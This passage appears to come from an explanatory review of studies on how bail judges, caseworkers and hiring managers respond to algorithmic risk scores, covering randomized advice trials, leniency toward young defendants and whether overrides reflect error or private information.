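These comparisons assume that, among calls with the same correct score, the fault was unrelated to anything else that affected workers' decisions. That is uncertain, because the fault affected some kinds of information more than others and may have been concentrated in certain families. Some recalculated scores also differed from the originals because the records had changed since the call, for example when officials identified a different person as the perpetrator. These recalculated scores include facts that nobody had at the time.

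Workers could also read the family records and hear what the caller said. They may have caught errors because they had the facts that the software had misread, so the result doesn't show that they could spot a mistake in a score calculated from correct data. Most errors were also small, and the recalculated score is only a prediction.

### Advice at random

Randomly deciding when an official sees advice removes most of these doubts. It also partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as correct if the person would have committed misconduct on a signature bond, and a signature bond as correct if the person would not have. They can't observe the first of these, but they can still calculate how advice changes the total number of errors. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

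| Out of 100 people | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 65 | 66 |
| Signature bond, misconduct | 15 | 12 |
| Cash bail | 20 | 22 |

Because of the random assignment, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. For every 100 people, one more of them got a signature bond when the judge had advice, so one fewer must have got unnecessary cash bail. Three fewer people got a signature bond and then committed misconduct. Advice therefore prevented four errors per 100 people, although nobody knows how many errors the judge made in total.

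For this to work, the advice must affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so arrested people must not know whether the judge saw it. If the same judge hears cases with and without the advice, they might also apply what they learn from it to the cases without it, which would hide part of the effect.

In the real trial, advice did not change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the algorithm alone. They lacked the outcomes needed for this comparison only in the 7–9% of cases where the judge had set cash bail against the algorithm's recommendation, so they calculated the range of results possible given the missing outcomes. Always following the algorithm would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

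This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that an algorithm did better than 90% of judges, because Ben-Michael and colleagues did not hold strictness constant. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. If most people would behave well on a signature bond, a stricter rule makes more errors even if it ranks people by risk just as well. With a more lenient cut-off, the algorithm's scores might have done as well as the judge. The two algorithms also differ, so the Dane County one may be worse at ranking.

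The small effect of advice in Dane County is typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the evidence on judges and concludes that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Liu and colleagues also describe a large pilot study that randomly gave caseworkers access to a tool for choosing programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations.

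### Error, private information or another goal

An official who overrules an algorithm may be wrong, may have information the algorithm doesn't use, or may care about something other than the outcome it predicts. A researcher who measures only the predicted outcome will count overrides made for another goal as errors.

Virginia's courts provide the clearest evidence of another goal. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the algorithm gives them higher risk scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the scores affected defendants under 23 compared with older ones, and simulated what would have happened if courts had always followed the recommendations:

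| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Courts therefore avoided most of the extra punishment that the algorithm recommended for young people. The 2024 version reports that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Which result is better depends on how much people value leniency toward young people, and data on reoffending don't measure that.

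Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same leniency toward the young affects bail decisions, and that earlier studies therefore exaggerated judges' errors. Angelova and colleagues partly address this concern. The bail judges they studied may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar within separate age groups, where leniency toward the young should matter much less. Giving more weight to more serious crimes also made little difference, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues similarly checked whether managers who made many exceptions were choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more. They found no sign of this in the firms with data on hourly output.

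To test whether judges had useful private information, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group of judges using only the facts available to the original algorithm. Any difference between the judges and their imitation comes from other things that influenced the judges. The best judges did better than their imitation, so their private information helped, while the other judges did worse than theirs, so the other things they considered made their decisions less accurate. In a survey, the best judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

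Some of the judges' behaviour is hard to explain by either useful information or a legitimate goal. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct. Career concerns may also matter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

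The evidence therefore suggests that error explains many overrides in bail and hiring, although it is stronger for bail, where cases were assigned at random. Differences between judges also seem to persist. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But the best judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, so limiting the number of overrides would restrict the best judges as much as the worst.
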